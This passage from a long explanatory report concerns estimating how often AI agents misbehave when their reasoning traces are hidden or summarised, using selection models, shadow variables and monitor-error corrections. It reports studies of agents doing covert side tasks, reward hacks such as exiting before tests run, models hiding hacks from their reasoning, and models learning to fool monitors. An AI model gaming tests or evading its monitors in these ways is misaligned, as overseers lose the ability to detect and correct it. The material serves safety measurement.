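Without Z, Heckman's model cannot estimate the correlation from the company's long runs. The yes/no model has three unknowns, which are the visibility rate, the misbehaviour rate and the correlation. The log contains only two facts about these runs, that 8% are visible and that 7.75% of the visible ones misbehaved. Correlations of 0, −0.25 and +0.25 all fit the log perfectly. A correlation of 0 implies that 7.75% of all long runs misbehaved, −0.25 implies about 18%, and +0.25 implies about 3%.

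With more recorded features, software would estimate the correlation even without Z. But λ would then be a curved function of the same features that already predict behaviour, so the estimate would depend on the exact shape of the normal distribution, which nobody can check for the hidden runs.

A suitable Z lets us calculate the misbehaviour rate among some of the hidden runs. Suppose an outside change raises the visible share of one kind of run from 20% to 80% without affecting what the agents do, and every run that would have been visible before is still visible. Misbehaviour among the visible runs rises from 5% to 8%. The newly visible runs make up 60% of the total, and their misbehaviour rate is therefore (0.8 × 8% − 0.2 × 5%)/0.6, or 9%. This calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution, which Heckman's model needs only to extrapolate to the 20% of runs that are still hidden.

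### A fault that emptied summaries overnight

The fault that left "concise" summaries empty in March 2026 is a good candidate for Z. According to *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, it began on 26 or 27 March and affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. The developer who reported it saw it in several projects, at every level of reasoning effort, and without tools in the request. In one example, GPT-5.2 wrote 302 reasoning tokens about a small arithmetic puzzle and returned no summary. The "auto" and "detailed" settings still worked. Another forum member reproduced the fault and reported it to OpenAI.

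So the gap seems to have depended on the date, the model and the setting, not on what the agent did. The response also listed the model as a version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025, which suggests that OpenAI had not replaced the model when the summaries disappeared. OpenAI could still have changed something else that week. A company with other traffic on "auto" could check whether misbehaviour in that traffic changed at the same time. If it did not, that would strengthen the case for treating the fault as unrelated to behaviour.

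But the fault removed every summary for the affected requests, so the company has no visible runs from which to calculate their misbehaviour rate. It can instead apply the visible rate from just before the fault to the fault's first days, provided the tasks had not changed. If 95% of runs had summaries in that earlier period, λ is only 0.11 and the rate needs little correction. If many summaries were already missing then, the comparison provides no information about the runs that lacked them.

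The end of the gap is less useful. The developer restored the summaries by switching to the other settings, which made responses one or two seconds slower. A monitor might catch more misbehaviour in a detailed summary than in a concise one, so a higher rate of detected misbehaviour after the switch would not necessarily mean that the agent had got worse.

A change of default display does not work as Z if it comes with a new model, even though it looks similar in a log. If a company lost its summaries by moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the new model might also misbehave more or less often than the old one. Any difference between the two periods could be due to the model, and the company cannot use the old rate for the new runs without assuming that the models behave alike.

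Other incidents are harder to use. Whether o3 returned a summary depended partly on the run itself. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user reports that summaries disappeared from OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 9 July 2026, while the company's API still returned them. This is another abrupt change with a known date, but before relying on it, an overseer would have to check whether the same update changed how Codex works.

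### Shadow variables

Another approach uses a proxy for misbehaviour that is available for every run. It is a shadow variable if, among runs with the same recorded features and the same true outcome, it is unrelated to whether the trace is visible. If F is the proxy, the condition is:

P(F | Y, X, R = 1) = P(F | Y, X, R = 0)

An action-only monitor's flag is an obvious candidate. Suppose such a monitor flags 16 of the company's 400 visible long runs, and a full reading shows that 12 of these misbehaved. Its catch rate is 12 in 31, or 38.7%, and its false-positive rate is 4 in 369, or 1.1%. It also flags 276 of the 4,600 hidden long runs, or 6%. If the monitor is equally accurate on hidden runs and h is their misbehaviour rate, then:

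0.387 × h + 0.011 × (1 − h) = 0.06

The solution is about 13%, compared with 7.75% among visible long runs. This gives the company an estimate of delta for long runs, about 1.7, so it doesn't have to choose a value. The overall rate is then about 6.4%.

Standard shadow-variable methods also require the proxy to distinguish the possible outcomes well enough to give a single answer. Any monitor that flags runs with and without misbehavior at different rates meets this requirement when the outcome is yes/no, but it is harder to meet when the outcome has several levels. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed weak shadow variables, which drop the requirement but may give a range of answers. In one of their simulations, with a six-point rating and a yes/no proxy, the range for the average rating was 3.89 to 4.13, and the true average was 3.90.

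The customer-service tests mentioned earlier come from a later version of Chen and colleagues' paper and used 3,300 conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated every conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers had language models play customers and decide whether to leave a rating, then hid the ratings those customers would not have left. They used other prompts to produce scores that served as shadow variables. With these scores, the average range was 0.23 rating points wide.

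The midpoints of the ranges were off by 0.06 points on average, about 41% less than the error of standard methods, including Heckman's. This was not a strong test of Heckman's model, though, because it had only the scores to predict visibility, and the researchers had designed those to be as unrelated to visibility as possible.

The main assumption held approximately. Among customers with the same true rating, the chance of leaving a rating varied by less than 4.5 percentage points with the score. But the customers were simulated, and real traces may go missing for reasons the simulation did not include.

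Prompt wording also mattered. Asking the model to score as a neutral auditor gave narrower ranges than asking it to imitate the particular customer, and yes/no questions about whether the issue was resolved worked best. For agents, this suggests asking a monitor whether the agent deleted a file it had no permission to delete, rather than whether the agent seems deceptive.

### Whether an action-only monitor can serve

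An action-only monitor's score is a reasonable shadow variable when a display setting or a fault hid the traces and the visible and hidden runs come from the same model doing similar work. The same version of the monitor should score every run without seeing the traces or the display setting. Under these conditions, there is little reason for its accuracy to differ between visible and hidden runs.

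A safety filter is a harder case because it may hide runs in which the agent wrote openly about a harmful plan, and those plans may be easier or harder than average to recognise from the actions. The monitor's catch rate on visible runs would then be wrong for hidden ones. If it caught misbehaving hidden runs only half as often, the same 276 flags would imply an overall rate of 12.8% instead of 6.4%.

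Chen and colleagues also provide a sensitivity analysis for this assumption. It lets the odds of a hidden trace vary with the proxy, within a chosen factor of the average for runs with the same outcome and features. With a factor of 1.5, the company's overall rate could be anywhere from 4.0% to 10.1%. The data can sometimes show that the assumption is false. For example, if the monitor had flagged only 0.2% of hidden long runs, below its false-positive rate of 1.1%, the equation would have given a negative misbehaviour rate.

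Even if the assumption holds, the catch rate is uncertain because it comes from only 31 misbehaving runs. Its 95% interval is about 24% to 56%, and that uncertainty alone allows an overall rate between 4.5% and 10.4%.

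## Comparing models when only some traces can be read

Most of the estimates so far assumed that whoever read a trace judged it correctly. Real monitors raise false alarms and miss some misbehaviour, and they usually miss more when they can't read the reasoning. This makes it hard to compare models by how often they are flagged. Suppose the company's monitor flags 8% of runs on an open-weight model, whose traces it reads, and 8% of runs on a hosted model, whose traces are hidden. The hosted model has probably misbehaved more often, because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour.

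### Correcting a flag rate

The size of the difference depends on the monitor's catch rate, which is the share of misbehaving runs it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of innocent runs it flags. If p is the true misbehaviour rate, flags come from both kinds of run:

flag rate = catch rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

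true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

This is the equation that the company solved earlier to estimate misbehaviour among its hidden long runs.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey of pregnant people in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 participants, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the rate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false-positive rate comes from only 32 people.

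The false-positive rate matters most when the thing being counted is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for harmful posts online. If 1% of runs contain misbehavior, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the other runs produces about as many false alarms as there are real cases.

Edwards and colleagues also combine the correction with weighting for missing data. The company can do the same with its log of 10,000 runs, where weighting by run length raised the visible-only estimate from 1% to 4.0%. If the monitor that read those traces catches 80% of misbehaving runs and flags 0.5% of innocent ones, the corrected rate is (4.0 − 0.5)/(80 − 0.5), or 4.4%.

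This shortcut works only if the monitor's error rates are the same for short and long runs, and in the log they appear to differ. The monitor flagged 9 of the 3,600 visible short runs, but a false-positive rate of 0.5% should have produced about 18 false alarms. For short runs alone, the formula gives a negative misbehaviour rate. The company would have to measure the monitor's error rates separately for short and long runs.

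A correction that scales up a monitor's flags cannot help when the monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of customer-transaction agents that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch, it raised no flags at all.

### METR's experiment with GPT-5

In January 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an experiment on how much traces help a monitor. METR gave each agent a main task and a side task to complete without attracting attention. The 6 main tasks ranged from looking up a vote count on Wikipedia to a long machine-learning exercise, and the 9 side tasks ranged from copying a line of text into a file to installing software with a known security hole. METR told the monitor about only the main task. The monitor read the run and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR set each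 monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of runs in which the agent did only the main task.

On runs where GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without its traces and 80% with them. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had only summaries of the traces.

METR's opening summary gives a gain of over 50 points for GPT-5, which is almost certainly out of date. According to the list of corrections at the end, METR first reported 39% without traces and 92% with them, then changed these figures to 30% and 88% in late January. In July it found that those were wrong too and replaced them with 52% and 80%. The summary's figure fits either of the earlier pairs but not the latest, which gives a gain of 28 points.

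Even the corrected comparison may not be entirely like for like. Runs with visible reasoning covered only some of the main tasks, and at OpenAI's request METR monitored those runs only with OpenAI's models. The catch rates also leave out runs too long for a monitor to process, and runs that included a trace were too long most often. METR suspects that shorter runs are easier to monitor, so the 80% may be somewhat too high.

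### Two models with the same flag rate

METR's figures can illustrate the comparison between the company's two models. For simplicity, suppose the company's monitor performs on the open-weight model as METR's did on GPT-5 with traces, and on the hosted model as METR's did on GPT-5 without them.

| | Open-weight model, traces read | Hosted model, traces hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 8% | 8% |
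| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 52% |
| Corrected misbehaviour rate | 3/75 = 4.0% | 3/47 = 6.4% |

The hosted model misbehaves 1.6 times as often as the open-weight model, but the monitor flags both at the same rate. In 1,000 runs of the open-weight model, the monitor catches 32 of 40 misbehaving runs and raises 48 false alarms. In 1,000 runs of the hosted model, it catches about 33 of 64 misbehaving runs and raises about 47 false alarms. Most of the flags are false for both models.

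With only 1,000 runs per model, sampling error alone could explain the difference. The 95% interval for an 8% flag rate is 6.3% to 9.7%, which the correction converts to 1.8% to 6.2% for the open-weight model and 2.8% to 10.0% for the hosted model. The hosted model's interval is wider because the correction divides by the catch rate minus the false-positive rate, which is only 47 points when the traces are hidden.

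The false-positive rate is uncertain too. METR notes that even with 120 innocent runs, only about six of them determine the threshold. If the true false-positive rate were 3% for both models, the corrected rates would be 6.5% for the open-weight model and 10.2% for the hosted one. If it were 7%, they would be 1.4% and 2.2%. The hosted model's rate is about 1.6 times the open-weight model's in each case, so the ratio is more reliable than either rate. But this holds only if both models have the same false-positive rate. If it were 5% for the open-weight model and 7% for the hosted one, the corrected rates would be 4.0% and 2.2%, and the ranking would reverse.

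If a company measured the monitor's error rates on the open-weight model and used them for both models, it would estimate 4.0% for both and miss the difference between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared error rates can also exaggerate a false difference. Fiedler had language models judge whether Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, two open-weight models, had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

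The judge was much better at assessing Qwen 2.5 than Gemma 3. The share of right answers it accepted exceeded the share of wrong answers it accepted by 38 points for Qwen 2.5 but only 9 for Gemma 3. Using separate error rates for each model in the same formula removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++, which corrects the judge with labelled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

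Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the rates are high or clearly differ between models. Using a shared correction can mislead even when the rates are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind.

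Another option is to hide the open-weight model's traces from the monitor so that it has the same access to both models. This removes one source of difference, but catch rates can still differ between models. Without traces, METR's monitors caught Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72% of runs and GPT-5 in 52%, though METR warns that the two figures come from different mixes of runs. If they are taken at face value, correcting an 8% flag rate would give 4.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.4% for GPT-5.

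### Why a catch rate may not transfer

Misbehaviour rates do not reliably carry over from one model to another, and catch rates do not reliably carry over from one task to another. METR's 52% catch rate is an average over nine side tasks that METR chose. As the monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run when the side task was long or conspicuous, such as installing and running a tool that looks for security holes. In most of the runs it missed, the agent could work out an answer in its reasoning and then only had to write a number or a few words in a notes file.

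Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor without traces catches 90% of conspicuous misbehaviour and 14% of subtle misbehaviour, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs. If a test contains equal amounts of each kind of misbehaviour, the monitor catches 52%. At a company where four-fifths of the misbehaviour is subtle, it would catch only 29%, and an 8% flag rate would mean that 12.4% of runs misbehaved. If four-fifths were conspicuous, the same flag rate would mean that 4.3% of runs misbehaved. The company can't determine its own mix, because the monitor misses most of the subtle cases.

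METR's agents were also following instructions to do a side task, and few of them hid it well. GPT-5 ran the security tool twice and then printed the results, which made its purpose more obvious. METR had not trained or carefully prompted the agents to conceal anything, so an agent that was good at hiding would probably be caught less often. An agent that cut corners without considering whether it was monitored might be easier to catch than METR's, or harder if the shortcut looked like ordinary work.

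### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI has built a broader set of tests to measure how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing. It published them in December 2025, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. OpenAI sorts them into three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
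- Process evaluations use problems with only a few known routes to a solution, and ask whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that a separate check can confirm, such as cheating on a coding task, and ask whether the monitor detects it.

The score, g-mean², multiplies the catch rate by the share of negative cases that the monitor leaves unflagged (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. METR's averages for GPT-5 would give 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 with traces and 0.52 × 0.95 = 0.49 without them.

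A g-mean² score cannot replace the two error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula. A monitor with a 95% catch rate and a 20% false-positive rate also scores 0.76, but it could hardly produce an 8% flag rate, because false positives alone would exceed that. Anyone who publishes a score for comparisons should publish both rates with it.

OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, monitors that read the traces did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, so a company comparing two models should record the reasoning effort it set for each. Monitors' performance varied by subject and was very poor on Scruples, which tests whether they can spot reasoning about pleasing the user.

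An earlier experiment at OpenAI measured the gap. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model during training. That model had found two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work, either exiting the program before all the tests had run or raising an error that made the tests skip. When the monitor saw only the model's actions, it caught 40% of the early exits and 80% of the skipped tests. When it also saw the traces, it caught 93% and 97%. Across both hacks, the catch rate rose from 60% to 95%.

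These rates apply only to two hacks that the researchers already knew about and could find by searching the code for particular text. Baker and colleagues say that, anecdotally, they found few other hacks that the monitor had missed, but they acknowledge there may be many that nobody noticed.

#### Scores that depend on which cases remain

OpenAI's intervention tests also have a selection problem. A monitor can detect a hint's influence only if the hint changes the model's answers, so OpenAI asks each question many times with and without the hint and keeps only questions where the hint made the hinted answer more common. But about half of the questions on which the hint has no effect pass this filter by chance, and the monitor's score is then lowered for missing an influence that wasn't there.

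This produced a false alarm in OpenAI's original paper. During one training run, scores on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) appeared to fall, suggesting that the model was becoming harder to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to noise. Late in training, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging on the questions the filter kept. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question qualifies and the rest to score the monitor. Under the new rule, too few questions qualified after about step 600 to report a score.

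A missing score in these tests therefore does not mean the monitor failed. Two models' scores can also come from different questions, because a hint that changes one model's answer may not change the other's. A fair comparison would report how many questions qualified for each model and, if enough qualified for both, compare the models on those.

Access to traces also determines which models outsiders can compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies OpenAI's released tests to a new model, Beam. It compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because GLM-5.3-Flash exposes its full chain of thought. OpenAI's own comparison covered only those models from other developers that gave access to full traces, including DeepSeek and Kimi models. Results from models with open traces may be weak evidence about models whose developers hide their traces.

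A monitor's catch rate can change from one version of a model to the next, even when the traces are readable. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by The Stack, the model is significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even for a monitor that sees the full context. OpenAI also reports that Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning when instructed to, but was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. A company that switched from Sol to Astra and saw fewer flags would need to measure the catch rate again to learn whether the cause was better behaviour, a lower catch rate or both.

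### When a pooled score hides a failure

An average catch rate can look good even if the monitor fails on the cases where it needs the traces. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) studied 1,095 reward hacks, in which an agent working on command-line coding tasks passed a task's automatic check without doing the intended work. About 77% of the hacks could be detected from the agent's actions alone. A monitor that saw only the actions missed the other 251 (23%), but a monitor that could read the reasoning caught them.

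Here is how two imaginary monitors might perform on 100 such hacks.

| | Number of hacks | Caught by monitor A | Caught by monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions give the hack away | 77 | 77 | 59 |
| Only the reasoning gives it away | 23 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 77 |

Both monitors have a pooled catch rate of 77%, but monitor A gets no useful information from the traces. With a 5% false-positive rate, its g-mean² score would be 0.73, close to the 0.76 calculated from METR's figures for GPT-5 with traces. If a new agent's actions revealed only half of its hacks, monitor A's catch rate would fall to 50%, while monitor B's would still be about 77%. If the agent's actions revealed none of its hacks, monitor A would raise only false alarms. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then give an estimated misbehaviour rate of zero or below, however often the agent cheated.

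A developer should therefore report the catch rate separately for cases that an action-only monitor misses. Which cases those are depends on the monitor. When Shiromani and Richter tried other action-only monitors and false-positive rates, the share of hacks that needed the reasoning to be caught ranged from about 10% to 44%. Reasoning was also needed more often for hacks that left work undone (34%) than for those that tampered with something (9%).

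These figures are relevant to the company's earlier assumption that at least half of hidden misbehaviour shows in actions. Even at the 44% end, the action-only monitor flagged more than half of the hacks. But a flag is weaker than proof, and the company's assumption was about proven cases. The company's misbehaving runs may also be of a different kind, and Baker and colleagues' 40% for early exits suggests that this matters.

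### Checking only the flagged runs

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which runs contain misbehavior. METR knew because it had assigned the side tasks. A company with ordinary logs has to read the runs to find out, and it will usually start with the flagged ones. If it reads no others, the monitor will have caught every case the company confirms, so the catch rate will appear to be 100%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method of correcting for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008) explain the bias with an invented cancer screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. The other 400 have a normal scan, and biopsies of 40 of them find 5 cancers. Among patients who have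 a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

The correction applies the rate in each group to everyone in that group:

1. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with an abnormal scan had cancer, so about 67 of all 100 did.
2. One-eighth of the biopsied patients with a normal scan had cancer, so about 50 of all 400 did.
3. The scan therefore caught 67 of about 117 cancers, or 57%.

The scan's false-positive rate also changes, from 42% to 9%. The method is the same stratification the company used, with test result in place of run length. It similarly assumes that, among patients with the same result, the choice of whom to check is unrelated to who has the disease. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, pass on the advice to check a random sample of people who test negative.

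Reading a small share of the unflagged runs may not be enough to estimate the catch rate reliably. Suppose the company's monitor flags 500 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers confirm misbehaviour in 300 of them. The reviewers then read 100 of the 9,500 unflagged runs, chosen at random. If they find one misbehaving run, it represents 95, so the estimated catch rate is 300 in 395, or 76%. If they find two, the estimate drops to 61%. If they find none, the estimate is 100%, but up to about 3% of the unflagged runs could still have misbehaved, and the catch rate could then be as low as about 51%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their simulations and concluded that the standard corrections are inadequate when reviewers find few missed cases.

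Safety researchers have begun to check unflagged runs too, though often only a few. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested three automated judges on ten runs each, including flagged, unflagged and borderline ones, and weighted the results to represent all runs. One judge's estimated catch rate was 100%. The paper says the check was meant to find serious faults in the judges, not to put a tight bound on their errors.

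Hidden traces make verification bias worse. Reviewers of the hosted model can confirm misbehaviour only when the actions prove it, and an action-only monitor is most likely to flag those same cases. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour they can confirm but only 52% of all misbehaviour. With a flag rate of 8% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the company would estimate the hosted model's misbehaviour rate at 3.5%, when the correct estimate is 6.4%. It would wrongly conclude that the hosted model was safer than the open-weight one, whose rate is 4.0%.

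## What summaries and written reasoning leave out

A monitor that reads a summary of an agent's reasoning can miss misbehaviour for three reasons. The agent may never write down the thought that reveals the misbehaviour, the summary may omit that thought, or the monitor may read it and fail to flag the run. A low catch rate does not show which of these caused the misses.

### The chance of detection

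Let w be the chance that a misbehaving agent writes something incriminating in its raw trace. Let s be the chance that the summary keeps it once it is there, and m the chance that the monitor flags the run when the summary contains it. Then:

chance of detection = w × s × m

Each chance is conditional on the step before, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. It leaves out runs that the monitor flags because of the actions or by luck. With invented values of 80%, 75% and 90%, 100 misbehaving runs would go like this:

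| Step | Runs still detectable | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misbehaves | 100 | |
| It writes something incriminating | 80 | 20 |
| The summary keeps it | 60 | 20 |
| The monitor flags the run | 54 | 6 |

A perfect monitor would still catch only 60 of the 100 from summaries. If the monitor read the raw traces and flagged 90% of the incriminating ones, it would catch 72. But raw traces are longer and messier than summaries, so m may fall when s rises to 100%. If the monitor flagged only 65% of the incriminating raw traces, it would catch 52, slightly fewer than from summaries.

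### Thoughts that never reach the trace

Researchers have known for some time that a model's written reasoning can omit some of what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that when a question contained a hint, reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used it without mentioning it in their traces.

Google has since published an example of w falling during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

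These percentages have different denominators. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% is the relative fall in how often hacking-related terms appeared. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all reward hacks at the start and end of training. The passage also reports that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If we assume that the hacks also increased by 26%, the numbers are as follows.

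| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the trace | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen by only 10%. The 61% could only be the fall in the number of openly mentioned hacks if the total number of hacks fell by almost half, but Google's evidence suggests that the total rose. An overseer who tracked hacking-related words would have reported a large improvement even though the model was probably cheating more.

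This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

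Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough, however. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained small Qwen models on three tasks, each with a loophole:

- In a coding task, a program could pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests.
- In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
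- In a translation task, the model had to restate a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward depended only on whether the statement compiled, so an empty one would pass.

In the mathematics and Lean tasks, a monitor that read the traces became much less accurate even when training rewarded only passing the task. The traces looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, but the final answers used the loophole. When Anwar and colleagues also rewarded the model for looking innocent to the monitor, the monitor did worse on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

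They also had GPT-5.4-mini score the final traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how completely a trace explains the route to the answer. Legibility was above 3.9 in every case. The coverage scores were much lower:

| What training rewarded | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| The task and looking innocent | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
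| The task, looking innocent and an informative trace | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

A trace can be easy to read and still leave out most of what matters. Coverage scores can also mislead, because a fuller account of the reasoning isn't necessarily more accurate. In coding and mathematics, rewarding the model for looking innocent raised coverage even though the monitor became worse at detecting cheating.

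The bottom row of the table shows a possible remedy. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a trace for making the model's answer much more predictable than traces from other attempts at the same question did. For example, if an answer has a probability of 80% given its own trace and an average of 20% given the traces from 16 attempts, the reward before scaling is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. With this reward, the model stopped cheating on the coding task, never began cheating on the mathematics task and cheated less on the Lean task.

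A model could game this reward by copying its answer into the trace. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained the larger model gpt-oss-120b on science questions and told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. But their judge found explicit attempts to exploit the grading in only about 1% of cases, and the estimated information in the traces changed little.

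These experiments are better evidence that misleading traces can arise than of how often they do, because the researchers had shown the model examples of cheating before the coding experiment, and the prompt in the mathematics experiment contained a hint about the loophole.

Whether an agent writes down a plan can also depend on who it thinks is reading. In tests on SHADE-Arena, a set of long personal-assistant tasks with a hidden harmful side task, researchers told some agents that they had a private scratchpad but showed it to the monitor. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better when agents had been told this than when they knew everything was being watched. Monitors that saw only the actions did about equally well either way, so the agents apparently wrote more openly without sabotaging more subtly.

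Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their traces. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. An overseer who has measured w on one model should therefore not assume the same value for another.

### Blackwell's ordering

A summary can keep or lose what is in the raw trace. In 1951, the mathematician David Blackwell proved that an ideal reader never does better with a processed signal, such as a summary, than with the original, whatever decision the reader has to make.

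Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, writes the relation between the two signals as:

Qᵢ(y) = Σₓ Pᵢ(x) × K(x, y)

Here i is the true state, either misbehaving or innocent. In state i, raw trace x has probability Pᵢ(x) and summary y has probability Qᵢ(y). K(x, y) is the probability that the summariser turns trace x into summary y. K does not depend on i because the trace is the summariser's only input.

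A reader with the raw trace can apply any rule for flagging summaries by first summarizing the trace with K. This gives exactly the same catch rate and false-positive rate as applying the rule to the summaries alone. The reader can also use any better rule that the raw trace allows.

Here is an example with invented figures.

| Raw trace | Misbehaving runs | Innocent runs | Chance that the summary mentions a shortcut |
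|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a forbidden shortcut | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Hesitates about the rules | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Contains nothing unusual | 20% | 90% | 0% |

Flagging every summary that mentions a shortcut catches 46% of misbehaving runs (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and flags 2% of innocent runs. A reader of the raw traces who flags only those that describe a shortcut catches 50% with no false alarms. If missing a case would be very harmful, the reader can also flag the hesitant traces, which catches 80% but flags 10% of innocent runs. No rule based on these summaries can achieve either result.

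The theorem requires that the summariser have no relevant information that the reader lacks. For example, if the summariser saw the results of tool calls and the reader did not, the summary could contain something new.

The ordering is also partial, so it does not rank every pair of signals. An overseer usually can't reconstruct an action log from a summary, or a summary from an action log, so which is more useful can depend on the decision. A higher average score doesn't make a signal better for every decision. Liu constructs two signals about three possible states, and the first signal scores higher than the second on a whole set of standard measures of information. Yet for any number of observations, the second signal is better for some decision.

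This gives an overseer negotiating access a reason to ask for raw traces, even if the monitor works better on shorter text. Liu points out that someone with a rich log can degrade it, but a poorer log can't always support the decisions that a richer one would.

### The small gain from Claude Sonnet 4.5's summaries

In METR's experiment with hidden side tasks, giving monitors GPT-5's raw traces raised their average catch rate by 28 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had only summaries, which raised the catch rate from 72% to 78%. METR suggests this gain may have been smaller because the summaries left out useful evidence, or because monitors already caught Claude so often from its actions that there was little room to improve.

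We can partly check the second explanation by comparing how much reasoning reduced the share of runs that monitors missed. Without reasoning, monitors missed 48 of every 100 GPT-5 runs, and the raw traces reduced that to 20, a fall of 58%. They missed 28 of every 100 Claude runs, and the summaries reduced that to 22, a fall of 21%. If the summaries had removed as large a share of the misses as GPT-5's traces did, Claude's catch rate would have been about 88%. A high starting point alone therefore does not explain Claude's small gain, unless the Claude runs that monitors missed without reasoning were also harder to catch.

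Claude's runs may well have been harder, because the two agents' figures come from different mixes of runs. Claude may also have written less about the side task in its raw traces, in which case even a perfect summary would have helped little. METR's figures can't distinguish raw traces that rarely mentioned the side task from summaries that left those mentions out.

A direct test would be to give the same monitor both the raw traces and the summaries of the same runs. Anthropic could do this for Claude. An outside researcher could do it with an open-weight model by having another model write the summaries, though the result would apply only to that summariser and its instructions. If 80 misbehaving runs had incriminating raw traces and careful readers still found the evidence in 60 of the summaries, the estimate of s would be 75%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 84%.

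The test should use the kinds of misbehaviour the overseer cares about. A summariser that reliably reports an agent's main steps could still leave out a brief remark about breaking a rule. Its summaries could then be accurate on average but have a low s.

### Monitors that do better with less

Unlike Blackwell's ideal reader, real monitors have limited attention and don't make full use of every word. Some can't take in a whole run. In METR's experiment, 23% of runs were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for DeepSeek R1.

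Long text can also make monitors perform worse, even when they can read all of it. The researchers who ran the private-scratchpad tests compared four kinds of monitor on SHADE-Arena, on a set of machine-learning tasks and on a set of single-step programming tasks. The first kind saw only the agent's actions, the second saw only its reasoning, and the third saw both. In the fourth, one model read everything and picked out suspicious passages, and a second model judged the run from those passages and a description of the main task.

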